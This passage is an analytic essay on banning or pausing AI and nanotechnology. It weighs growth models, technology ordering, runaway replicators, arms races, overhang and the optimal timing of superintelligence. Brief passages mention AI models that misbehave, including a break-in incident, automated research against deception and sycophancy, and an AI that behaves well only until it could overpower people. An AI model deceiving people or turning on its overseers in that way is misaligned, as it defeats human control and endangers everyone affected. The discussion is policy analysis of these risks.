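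This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but a ban on AI and nanotechnology would stop only part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that delaying particular technologies may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything. They advise people who want to lower existential risk to support measures that are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. A ban on nanotechnology would probably have little effect on general progress today, because assemblers do not exist and few industries depend on the research. A ban on advanced AI is a harder case, because it would increasingly resemble a general slowdown as scientists in every field come to rely on AI.

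The model gives a different answer if the danger comes from developing new technologies (transition risk) rather than from having them. Stopping completely is then the safest path, because nobody carries out the remaining dangerous experiments. Progressing faster might make no difference, because people would run the same experiments sooner. If both kinds of risk exist, the safest rate of growth may be limited but is still above zero, according to a passage from the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Since AI is the standard example of a transition risk, someone can accept the whole model and still support a ban on developing it.

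Critics also doubt that growing wealth would bring safety. According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model because it tied the danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model withstands his criticism because in it the danger comes from technology itself. But they assume that governments respond sensibly, and they acknowledge work in which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that actual policy falls far short. If governments neglect safety for long enough, faster growth can increase the total risk.

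A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stopping might be better if the risk is low now and would become very high before it fell. If the second level in the earlier example carried a yearly risk of 2 percent instead of 0.2, passing through both levels would bring a total risk of about 88 percent, and stopping at the first level would be safer for more than 2,000 years. Stopping would still end in catastrophe eventually, but it would leave a long time to find another way of lowering the risk.

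### Heninger's optimistic case

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied resisted technologies for AI Impacts, thinks a world without advanced AI would probably carry on much as before. He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no American nuclear power plant begun after that year would open until 2023. People expected nuclear power to be the energy source of the future, so the listener might have guessed that the cause was a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, regulation made new plants too expensive, and other industries kept growing.

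Heninger expects something similar if governments stop AI. Researchers could still make progress on fusion, space travel and much else, and he thinks the typical person will be much richer in a hundred years even without AGI. He accepts that biological weapons, slow growth and threats to democracy are real problems, but he thinks the chance that they will cause death or dystopia within a century is well below 50 percent. People can also work on these problems directly. He thinks ordinary regulation could hold AI back, as it did nuclear power, though some pessimists expect a lasting ban to require a world police state.

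AI Impacts also quotes Altman as saying that humanity must either make AGI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". Heninger answers that Ord put the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million over the next century. At that rate, humanity could expect to wait a very long time if Altman meant asteroids literally.

The nuclear example is good evidence that stopping one technology doesn't have to wreck an economy. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because 45 years is too short to test that risk. If the risk of disaster is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 96 percent chance of surviving 45 years. Even at Alexander's 50 percent per century, the chance is about 73 percent. Someone who believed either figure would have expected those years to pass without a catastrophe.

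Giving up one technology can also lead people to rely on something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that opponents of nuclear power did not reduce the demand for electricity, so utilities burned more coal. A ban on advanced AI could have similar effects if, for example, laboratories took longer to develop a vaccine without it. But the example does not show that the substitute for AI would threaten human survival.

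Nuclear power may be a poor guide to AI. Electricity from a reactor is the same as from a coal plant, so an economy could do without reactors. But advanced AI might speed up research in every field, and nothing else could easily replace it. Heninger accepts that AI differs in some ways but thinks policymakers cannot yet be sure that it will bring such large benefits. That doubt was more reasonable in 2023, when he wrote, than it is now that AI has solved famous mathematical problems and does a growing share of research. Still, the difference between AI and nuclear power mainly suggests that a ban would give up large benefits. Losing them would affect humanity's survival only if people needed AI's discoveries to prevent a catastrophe.

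Many people who now expect disaster without AI thought until recently that AGI was decades away. If a few decades without it were so dangerous, they should have been alarmed then. They may have become more pessimistic because the prospect of AI made ordinary progress look inadequate, rather than because the other dangers became much worse.

Heninger's historical evidence covers pauses of about fifty years, which he considers useful for judging a hundred-year ban but not a thousand-year one. He doubts that a police state could maintain a ban for a thousand years any better than ordinary institutions could, since either would have to persuade each new generation that the ban was worth keeping. The estimates of background risk are similarly limited. Most support the view that humanity would probably survive a century without advanced AI or nanotechnology, but survival over a thousand years would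 depend much more on whether people had used the time to make engineered pandemics and nuclear war less likely.

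## Which technology should come first

A ban on both technologies might stop only one of them. Inspectors could count AI chips, but they would hardly know what to look for in a nanotechnology laboratory, so the ban would probably work better on AI. Nanotechnology might then be developed first, and people would have to cope with it without a superintelligence to help them.

### Bostrom's case for AI first

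Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be more dangerous to develop advanced nanotechnology before superintelligence than after it. He thought that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk in either case. A superintelligence that turned out well could then reduce or remove other existential risks, including the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without a superintelligence's help and then face the risk from superintelligence as well. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

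In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might help reduce the risk from nanotechnology by advising governments and by speeding up the technology so much that little time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defense. For example, if a dangerous replicator was ten years away and the defense fifteen, doing all the work ten times as fast would cut the period of exposure from five years to six months.

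Some invented numbers show how the order affects the total risk. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe whenever it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology carries a 5 percent risk if people face it alone, but only 1 percent if a well-behaved superintelligence already exists. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891, so the total risk is 10.9 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, so the total risk is 14.5 percent.

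A ban on AI alone could therefore increase the risk. If it held forever, humanity would face only the 5 percent risk from nanotechnology. If it held just long enough for nanotechnology to arrive first, the total risk would be 14.5 percent instead of 10.9 percent. Leaving aside all other dangers, the ban would need at least a 38 percent chance of holding forever to lower the risk. A ban on nanotechnology alone doesn't have this problem, because it makes Bostrom's preferred order more likely.

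### When nanotechnology first is safer

These numbers assume that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology came first because people had delayed AI, researchers would have had longer to work on AI safety. If a is the risk from AI after the delay, nanotechnology first is the safer order when

1 − 0.95(1 − a) < 0.109

which means that a must be below about 6.2 percent. The extra time would have to remove nearly two-fifths of the original risk from AI.

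| Order | Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| AI first, but superintelligence gives no protection | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Nanotechnology first | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Nanotechnology first, and the extra time makes AI safer | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Nanotechnology first, and it makes AI more dangerous | 15% | 5% | 19.3% |

The less dangerous nanotechnology is, the less the extra time has to reduce the risk from AI to make developing nanotechnology first the safer choice. If people facing nanotechnology alone ran a 2 percent risk instead of 5, developing it first would be safer once the risk from AI fell below about 9.1 percent.

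Bostrom later placed more value on having more time. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considered rapid progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. He thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the transition risk from AI.

In 2002, Bostrom had also allowed one exception to his preferred order. Some people hope to reach superintelligence by "uploading", which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. He thought nanotechnology would make this much easier, so anyone who considers uploads safer than artificial minds has a reason to want nanotechnology first.

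### How each technology could bring on the other

Nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous by providing much better computers. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) explains that faster computers could shorten the "takeoff", the period in which an AI improves itself from below human ability to far above it. People would have less time to correct its behavior. According to Open Philanthropy's review of the field, Drexler's book *Nanosystems* proposes computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. That is thousands of times more than an H100 chip's roughly 10¹² operations per second per watt, though the units are not quite the same.

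Nanotechnology would also make chip inspections less useful. Someone with a machine that builds processors from common chemicals would not need the few companies that make AI chips today.

Nanotechnology could help inspectors find secret AI projects by making sensors cheap and tiny. Umbrello and Baum still expect its overall effect on AI risk to be harmful, though they stress how little anyone knows about future AI.

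Umbrello and Baum also object that Bostrom's order assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good without a superintelligence to guide it. To test this, they consider its likely effects on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel. They expect great benefits from cheap solar panels and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Governments might also give up nuclear weapons in favor of cheap precision weapons. The main harms would come from violent groups and from a faster AI takeoff. They tentatively conclude that the benefits outweigh the harms, but say this could change if the risk from violent groups or AI proved large.

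That conclusion is about human welfare in general, and the opposite may be true for existential risk. If Ord's estimates are right, a technology that eliminated the existential risk from climate change and nuclear war would lower total existential risk over a century by only about 0.2 percentage points. That reduction would not make up for a 5 percent existential risk from the technology itself.

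AI could also lead to nanotechnology. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing, along with most other technologies that people can now foresee. A superintelligence with good goals could prepare defenses before anyone had a replicator to release. If its goals were bad, nanotechnology would be one of its weapons, but the 10 percent risk from AI already includes that disaster.

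A less capable AI would be a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. It might help engineers design an assembler years before anyone had a superintelligence that could defend against misuse. Progress in AI would then have brought nanotechnology before superintelligence, which is the order Bostrom wanted to avoid.

### Limits on runaway replicators

The case for hurrying toward superintelligence is stronger if nanotechnology is very dangerous. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that the simplest replicator able to live off plants and animals would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With no other limits, its descendants could convert the whole biosphere into more replicators in about three hours.

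Heat makes it very unlikely that a swarm of self-replicating machines could quickly consume life on Earth. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators by foreseeable methods would release about 100 megajoules of heat. A swarm that worked too fast would boil the water in the organisms it was consuming. To keep the Earth's average surface temperature at or below the boiling point, the last doubling alone would have to take about twelve days. A swarm that warmed the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish, and faster swarms would be easier to detect by their heat. Machines a thousand times as efficient could work much faster, but Freitas knew of no design for such a machine.

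Replicators would face other limits too. Ordinary winds would take about a month to spread them around the world from a single release point. Replicators might also run short of scarce elements. The designs of the time used so much sulfur that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough for defenders to respond, but by his own figures some scenarios would leave them little time. In one, airborne replicators live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. If they were already spread evenly through the atmosphere, they could go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight, about the least that instruments would detect, to blocking nearly all of it in three and a half hours. He proposed using a million launch sites, each releasing 88 kilograms of defensive machines that carry microscopic nets. Defenders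 would have to build those machines and put them in place beforehand, using nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

A deliberate attack would be even harder to stop. The attacker's machines could multiply unnoticed, then stop copying themselves and all attack at once. Freitas calculated that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth for such machines about once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic machines. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic meters and use about 0.1 percent of the power humanity generated at the time, but they would also be a surveillance system inside all of these organisms.

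Freitas's calculations make a sudden accidental catastrophe look implausible, but they are much less reassuring about an attack on a world without defenses. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage and copy themselves, with an exception for computer simulations, which he considered essential for preparing defenses.

Experts disagree about whether anyone would build gray goo as a weapon. Umbrello and Baum consider it too unlikely to matter much, because few people want to destroy all life and those few probably lack the skill. According to Open Philanthropy, Chris Phoenix has argued that someone will probably try eventually. Both he and Drexler expect other dangers from nanotechnology to arrive sooner.

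### Factories and arms races

As Drexler and Phoenix argued, manufacturing doesn't require free-roaming replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of gray goo had distracted from serious issues such as strategic competition between countries.

Eric Drexler's alternative is the "nanofactory", a desktop-sized or larger machine in which fixed devices would join molecules into small parts and then combine those into bigger ones. He explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) that it could make the pieces of another nanofactory, but only if its programming allowed that product. A nanofactory that got out of a laboratory would be about as dangerous as a printer. Designers could also prevent it from making weapons, but a government that wanted weapons would have no reason to accept that restriction.

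Nanofactories could multiply very quickly under their owners' control. *Nanosystems* proposes production systems that could double in less than three hours. In his late-1990s paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland considered what this would mean for rival states. He suggested that production machinery might double in as little as fifteen minutes and that a country might complete an enormous military buildup in a day.

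If the amount of machinery doubled every 15 minutes, a country that started one hour late would have one-sixteenth as much as its rival, so each side would feel strong pressure to start first. If doubling took a month, a country that started a week late would be only about 15 percent behind and would have time to negotiate. Gubrud's argument therefore depends heavily on nanotechnology being as fast as its supporters hope.

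He also expected crises to become more dangerous. Countries now hide nuclear missiles in submarines so that they can still retaliate after a surprise attack. Swarms of tiny sensors could find those submarines. If rival swarms of weapons mingled in the sea or in space, whichever side fired first could hit everything at once, and the other might have no time to respond.

Umbrello and Baum reply that arms races are not inevitable, since only ten countries have built nuclear weapons and only two of them raced without limit. But some governments abandoned their plans for nuclear weapons partly because of the expense, and cheap production would remove that obstacle.

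Gubrud's argument also weakens the case for developing AI first. He thought that military production fully automated by advanced AI would cause the same instability as nanotechnology. In the worked example, superintelligence cuts nanotechnology risk from 5 percent to 1 percent. That is plausible if the superintelligence keeps the peace between countries or if they all trust it. If two hostile governments each controlled a superintelligence, nanotechnology might be no safer than before, and the order would make no difference to the total risk.

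### Can anyone build it?

None of these dangers will arise if molecular manufacturing is impossible. The best-known debate about whether it is possible was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in December 2003 under the title *Nanotechnology*, with an introduction by Rudy Baum (Baum, 2003).

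Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to control individual atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers and would instead bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes and ribosomes do.

Smalley then asked what would replace the enzymes. Known enzymes need water, and living things that depend on them cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry the molecules, and holding them precisely would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

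Drexler was more convincing about fingers, since his designs didn't use them. Smalley's last objection was stronger because only experiments could answer it. Recent experiments in Ottawa show that at least a few such reactions work without water or enzymes, but the number demonstrated is still small.

Scientific reviews did not settle the dispute either. According to Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but said that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of such manufacturing. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines were possible.

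Drexler prefers a different route from the one in Ottawa. He told Open Philanthropy that engineers could start with devices made of biological molecules, which would assemble themselves in liquid and work like tiny 3D printers. Those devices would build better ones, leading in stages to dry factories that work with hard materials. Nobody has built a nanofactory yet. In 2015 Drexler did not expect one within ten years, although he thought a well-organized effort might manage it.

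AI has made the early part of this route easier. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported using AI to help design enzymes from scratch that carry out a multistep reaction. But a designed enzyme is still far from a factory. According to Open Philanthropy, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that soft biological machines could ever lead to the hard ones Drexler wants, and better protein design doesn't resolve that doubt.

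### The order now that AI is far ahead

When Bostrom made his argument, either technology could plausibly have arrived first. AI now does a growing share of scientific research, while no one has built a general assembler. Unless governments stop AI for a long time, something close to superintelligence will probably arrive before mature nanotechnology.

This greatly weakens Bostrom's argument that nanotechnology is a reason to hurry toward superintelligence. Suppose governments delay superintelligence by ten years, with a 5 percent chance that nanotechnology arrives in that time. With the other numbers unchanged, the delay lowers the total risk if it cuts the risk from AI from 10 percent to below about 9.8 percent. If nanotechnology were certain to arrive during the delay, the risk from AI would have to fall below 6.2 percent. Other dangers may still be reasons to hurry.

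A ban on AI that lasted for generations would give nanotechnology much longer to catch up, so the ban's supporters would also need a plan for replicators and nanotechnological arms races. They could restrict the most dangerous experiments, as Freitas proposed, and keep working on defenses.

Even without a ban, AI short of superintelligence could make nanotechnology arrive sooner. People who watched the field closely told Open Philanthropy around 2015 that dangerous capabilities were extremely unlikely to appear without warning, except perhaps from a secret crash program. That was before AI systems could do much research. A team that used AI to solve the remaining design problems might now give less warning, although it would still have to build and test real machines.

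*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) suggests designing defenses against advanced nanotechnology before anyone can build it. This could work because engineers will probably be able to simulate the technology well before they can construct it. The designs would be public, and countries would agree to deploy the defenses simultaneously so that none could use them to get ahead. AI could speed up this work, but it could also help attackers design weapons.

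Designing a defense doesn't mean anyone will install it. Peterson and colleagues point out that most of the techniques for making computers far more secure have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Companies and governments mostly kept building on insecure systems because replacing them would have been too expensive.

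## What a delay gains and what it costs

A delay gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe. It also leaves humanity exposed for longer to wars, pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. If survival is all that matters, a short formula is enough to compare these effects.

Let p be the risk of catastrophe if someone launched a superintelligence today, k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and b the yearly background risk. Assume that a successful superintelligence would end the background risk. After a delay of t years, the total risk is roughly

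bt + pe⁻ᵏᵗ

The first year of delay adds about b to this total and removes about kp, so delay helps if kp is greater than b. The total is lowest after

t = ln(kp/b)/k

years. If p is 0.2, k is 0.1 and b is 0.001, the best delay is about 30 years. By then the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent and the background risk has added about 3 percent, so the total is about 4 percent instead of 20. If k is only 0.005, kp equals b and the best delay is zero.

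| AI risk now (p) | Rate of safety progress (k) | Yearly background risk (b) | Best delay | Total risk after that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 9 years | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 69 years | 11% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.1% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 14 years | 11% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 7 years | 1.7% |

The formula slightly overstates how much risk waiting adds, because a background disaster makes no difference if AI would have killed everyone anyway. An exact calculation for the slowest case gives a best delay of about 36 years, but waiting that long would lower total risk by less than half a percentage point.

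In the 30-year example, a moratorium that ended too early or too late could still cut the total risk by more than half. The first ten years would lower it from 20 percent, the risk of launching at once, to about 8 percent. A hundred-year moratorium would leave it at about 9.5 percent. These results assume that safety work continues at the same rate throughout the delay, which critics of a pause doubt.

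### The 2023 debate about a pause

In September 2023, six months after the open letter asking laboratories to stop training larger models, the Effective Altruism Forum held an online debate about pausing AI. The announcement, *Debate series*, said that David Manheim would explain what a pause might involve and Nora Belrose would set out some of the risks. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary the following month, reported that the participants all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help.

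Manheim wanted countries and international companies to agree to pause large training runs, and thought the world could not safely delay its response. Bensinger (2023) supported him on these points in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. The participants in the debate largely agreed on what a successful pause would cover. As Astral Codex Ten described it, governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. They would leave smaller models alone or have an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration regulate them.

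Belrose replied in *AI pause will likely backfire* that during a pause, alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its developers intend, would enter another "winter". Researchers would keep producing plausible theories, but without new systems to test them on, false ones would become accepted. She thought this had happened before, when theorists misled both researchers and the public with ideas such as an AI that rigidly maximizes a single goal, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. She accepted that researchers would still do some good work.

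Belrose's argument is strongest against a halt to all AI research, because nobody could then run experiments. Under a ban on larger models, researchers could still study the existing ones. The models of 2026 are far more capable than any her opponents wanted to freeze in 2023, and they misbehave in ways worth studying, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

A pause can also be worthwhile even if it greatly slows safety work. If the pause in the 30-year example cut k in half, to 0.05, the best delay would be about 46 years and the total risk would fall to about 6 percent. The pause would stop being useful only if safety work slowed to about a twentieth of its original speed. Belrose could still be right if the remaining problems appear only in more powerful systems, because research on today's models might then make rapid progress on the wrong problems.

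### Safety research by AI

AI can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

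This suggests that safety work could speed up during a pause if laboratories were allowed to use their existing models for it. But someone had already identified each failure the agents worked on and found a way to measure it. Much of the danger from superintelligence comes from failures that nobody knows how to measure, such as good behavior that would last only until the machine could overpower people.

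AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do that well about once in 25 attempts.

During a pause, people would therefore still have to choose the research problems and judge the results, while AI did much of the work in between. That could raise k considerably for well-understood faults but only slightly for others. A pause that began later would give researchers more capable AI assistants, but those assistants would also be more dangerous if misaligned.

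### Overhang

Chip manufacturing and work on better algorithms may continue during a pause in AI training. The resulting buildup of unused computing power and knowledge, called an overhang, could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could build a superintelligence on consumer hardware, and no government could control it then.

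Suppose AI normally advances one step a year and becomes dangerous at the fourth step. A three-year pause begins now, but chips and algorithms keep improving as fast as they would have without it. When the pause ends, developers need six months to put those improvements to use, so they reach step three after three and a half years and the dangerous step after four and a half. The pause has delayed the danger by only six months, and developers have taken the first three steps in half a year instead of three years.

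If only 60 percent of the usual progress builds up during the pause, the dangerous step arrives after 5.7 years, a delay of 1.7 years. This assumption is more realistic, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. If the pause also stops work on chips and algorithms, nothing builds up, and the dangerous step is delayed by the full three years.

An overhang can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If safety work lowers the risk from AI at a rate of 0.1 a year, three years of work reduce it by about 26 percent. A jump that made AI about 35 percent riskier would cancel that gain. After a ten-year pause, the jump would have to make AI almost three times as risky to cancel the gain.

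Evidence from other technologies is mixed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but their laboratories kept designing them. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever built. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Battleship limits had a similar result. A 1922 treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, but after it expired at the end of 1936, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 65,000 tons.

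AI once had something like an overhang, even without a ban. Many researchers neglected neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s, while the video game industry paid for faster graphics chips. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a large network on two of those chips. It made errors on about 15 percent of images in a well-known contest, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up.

Other interruptions left no overhang. New nuclear reactors in Georgia, built after a decades-long gap in American reactor construction, opened years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost much of its experience. When the United States ended its ban on strep A vaccine trials, no vaccine quickly followed.

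These are a few well-known cases, so they can't show how common overhangs are. But they suggest that a jump is likely when people keep improving the ingredients during a pause, when the forbidden step is quick, and when rivals are eager to resume. A pause limited to training frontier AI would meet all three conditions. Governments could reduce the overhang by restricting chips and research as well, as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does. They could also lift the pause by gradually raising the limit on training, though this would work only if they could still enforce the limit.

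### A delay of ten million years

In the survival formula, the only drawback of a year's delay is that something might go wrong during that year. But a delay also postpones whatever good a superintelligence would do. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how large that loss might be if humanity eventually settled other galaxies. Enormous numbers of people could live there, so each year of delay would prevent a vast number of possible lives.

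Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who wants as much well-being as possible across all of time. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity could make good use of even one billion, a one-point better chance of survival would add 1 percent of that time on average, or ten million years.

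By this reasoning, the loss from postponing the benefits is negligible for any delay that governments might impose. The 30-year delay in the earlier example lowers total risk by 16 percentage points, which would be worth a delay of about 160 million years. Someone who accepts this reasoning should choose whatever delay gives humanity the best chance of survival.

The argument gives great weight to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Some philosophers deny that anyone is worse off for never having been born, and would give these people much less weight or none. Bostrom recognized in 2003 that speed matters more on such a view, because people alive now might die before the benefits arrive.

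### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom worked out what follows from that narrower view. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He does not look for the launch date that minimizes existential risk, and says in the preamble that he left that question for future work, which "might never get done".

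The simplest model in the paper compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. For a risk of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

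(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

A second model allows people to wait while safety improves. Let m be today's yearly death rate of 1/40, n the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, p the initial risk from AI, and r the rate at which that risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after

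t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

years, or immediately if the result is negative. This closely resembles the survival formula, but an individual's ordinary risk of dying has replaced humanity's background risk. That individual risk is about 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background risk in the 30-year example, so waiting becomes much more expensive.

The table shows the delay that gives people the highest life expectancy. "None" means launching immediately.

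| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The original table gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but the paper's own formula gives 31.4. A reader commenting on Bostrom spotted the error.

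Waiting is most worthwhile when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short delay is enough if safety improves quickly, but if it hardly improves, waiting reduces the risk very little and people die in the meantime.

The short delays in the table depend heavily on the assumption of a 1,400-year life expectancy. Suppose a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. Even people who cared only about their own lifespans would have good reason to wait if they doubted that superintelligence could defeat aging.

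### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. If they discount those benefits by 3 percent a year, the best delay for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

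People may also value their first extra decade more than their hundredth. With all these adjustments, the best delay for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year is 8.4 years. A launch after that delay would still have about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. The delays that are best under these models therefore leave risks that would be hard to defend to anyone who put human survival first.

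Bostrom bases his advice mainly on a model in which the speed of safety progress changes. He expects researchers to learn much faster once they have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they can study it directly and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

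If such a system already existed and carried a 20 percent risk, the best pause in the model would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 10 percent. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have the system, then perhaps pause briefly before scaling it up and deploying it.

If survival is the only goal, the best pause under the same schedule is much longer, about 33 years, assuming a 0.1 percent yearly background risk and the slower 5 percent rate in the middle years. But the additional 32 years would lower the total risk only from about 10.6 to 7.8 percent. A pause of just over six years would lower it to about 8.7 percent, because most of the safety gains come early. If Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, someone who cares only about survival would get most of the benefit from a pause of several years, but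 a short pause at the end would achieve little if the burst never comes.

The advice also assumes that developers will be able to stop when the time comes. Like Drexler, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leader to use up its lead taking extra precautions, but he says current leads are only a few months and it is unclear who is ahead. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers were idle.

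Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers can then launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. But the tests he simulates usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, testing cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortened the average wait by about two years, and the risk at launch rose slightly.

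He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programs. A temporary pause might also become permanent, as each new set of decision-makers found its own reasons to wait a little longer. He concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

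### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's statement about his narrow viewpoint "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while readers remember a case for rushing ahead. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and putting off the one about future generations, which may never appear.

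When readers made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately helps. That is a normal way to do philosophy. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating that this holds only on the narrow view, so Bostrom is partly responsible for the confusion.

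The models also leave out much of what people alive today want. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom, pointed out that people may want to have happy children, to keep the world from ending, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thought the effects of love for relatives might roughly cancel out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want their grandparents to be cured. But Häggström notes that this covers only relatives who are already alive. He also cares about future generations, and the calculation gives that preference no weight.

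Another reader of Bostrom supposed that people have a modest concern for future generations and would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The table compares three possible rules for this case. Total risk includes a background risk of 0.1 percent a year.

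| What people are trying to achieve | Delay | AI risk at launch | Total risk | Life expectancy of people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longest lives for people alive now | 8 months | 19% | 19% | About 1,120 years |
| The same, but giving up a tenth for future generations | 11 years | 6% | 7% | About 1,010 years |
| The best chance that humanity survives | 29 years | 1% | 4% | About 690 years |

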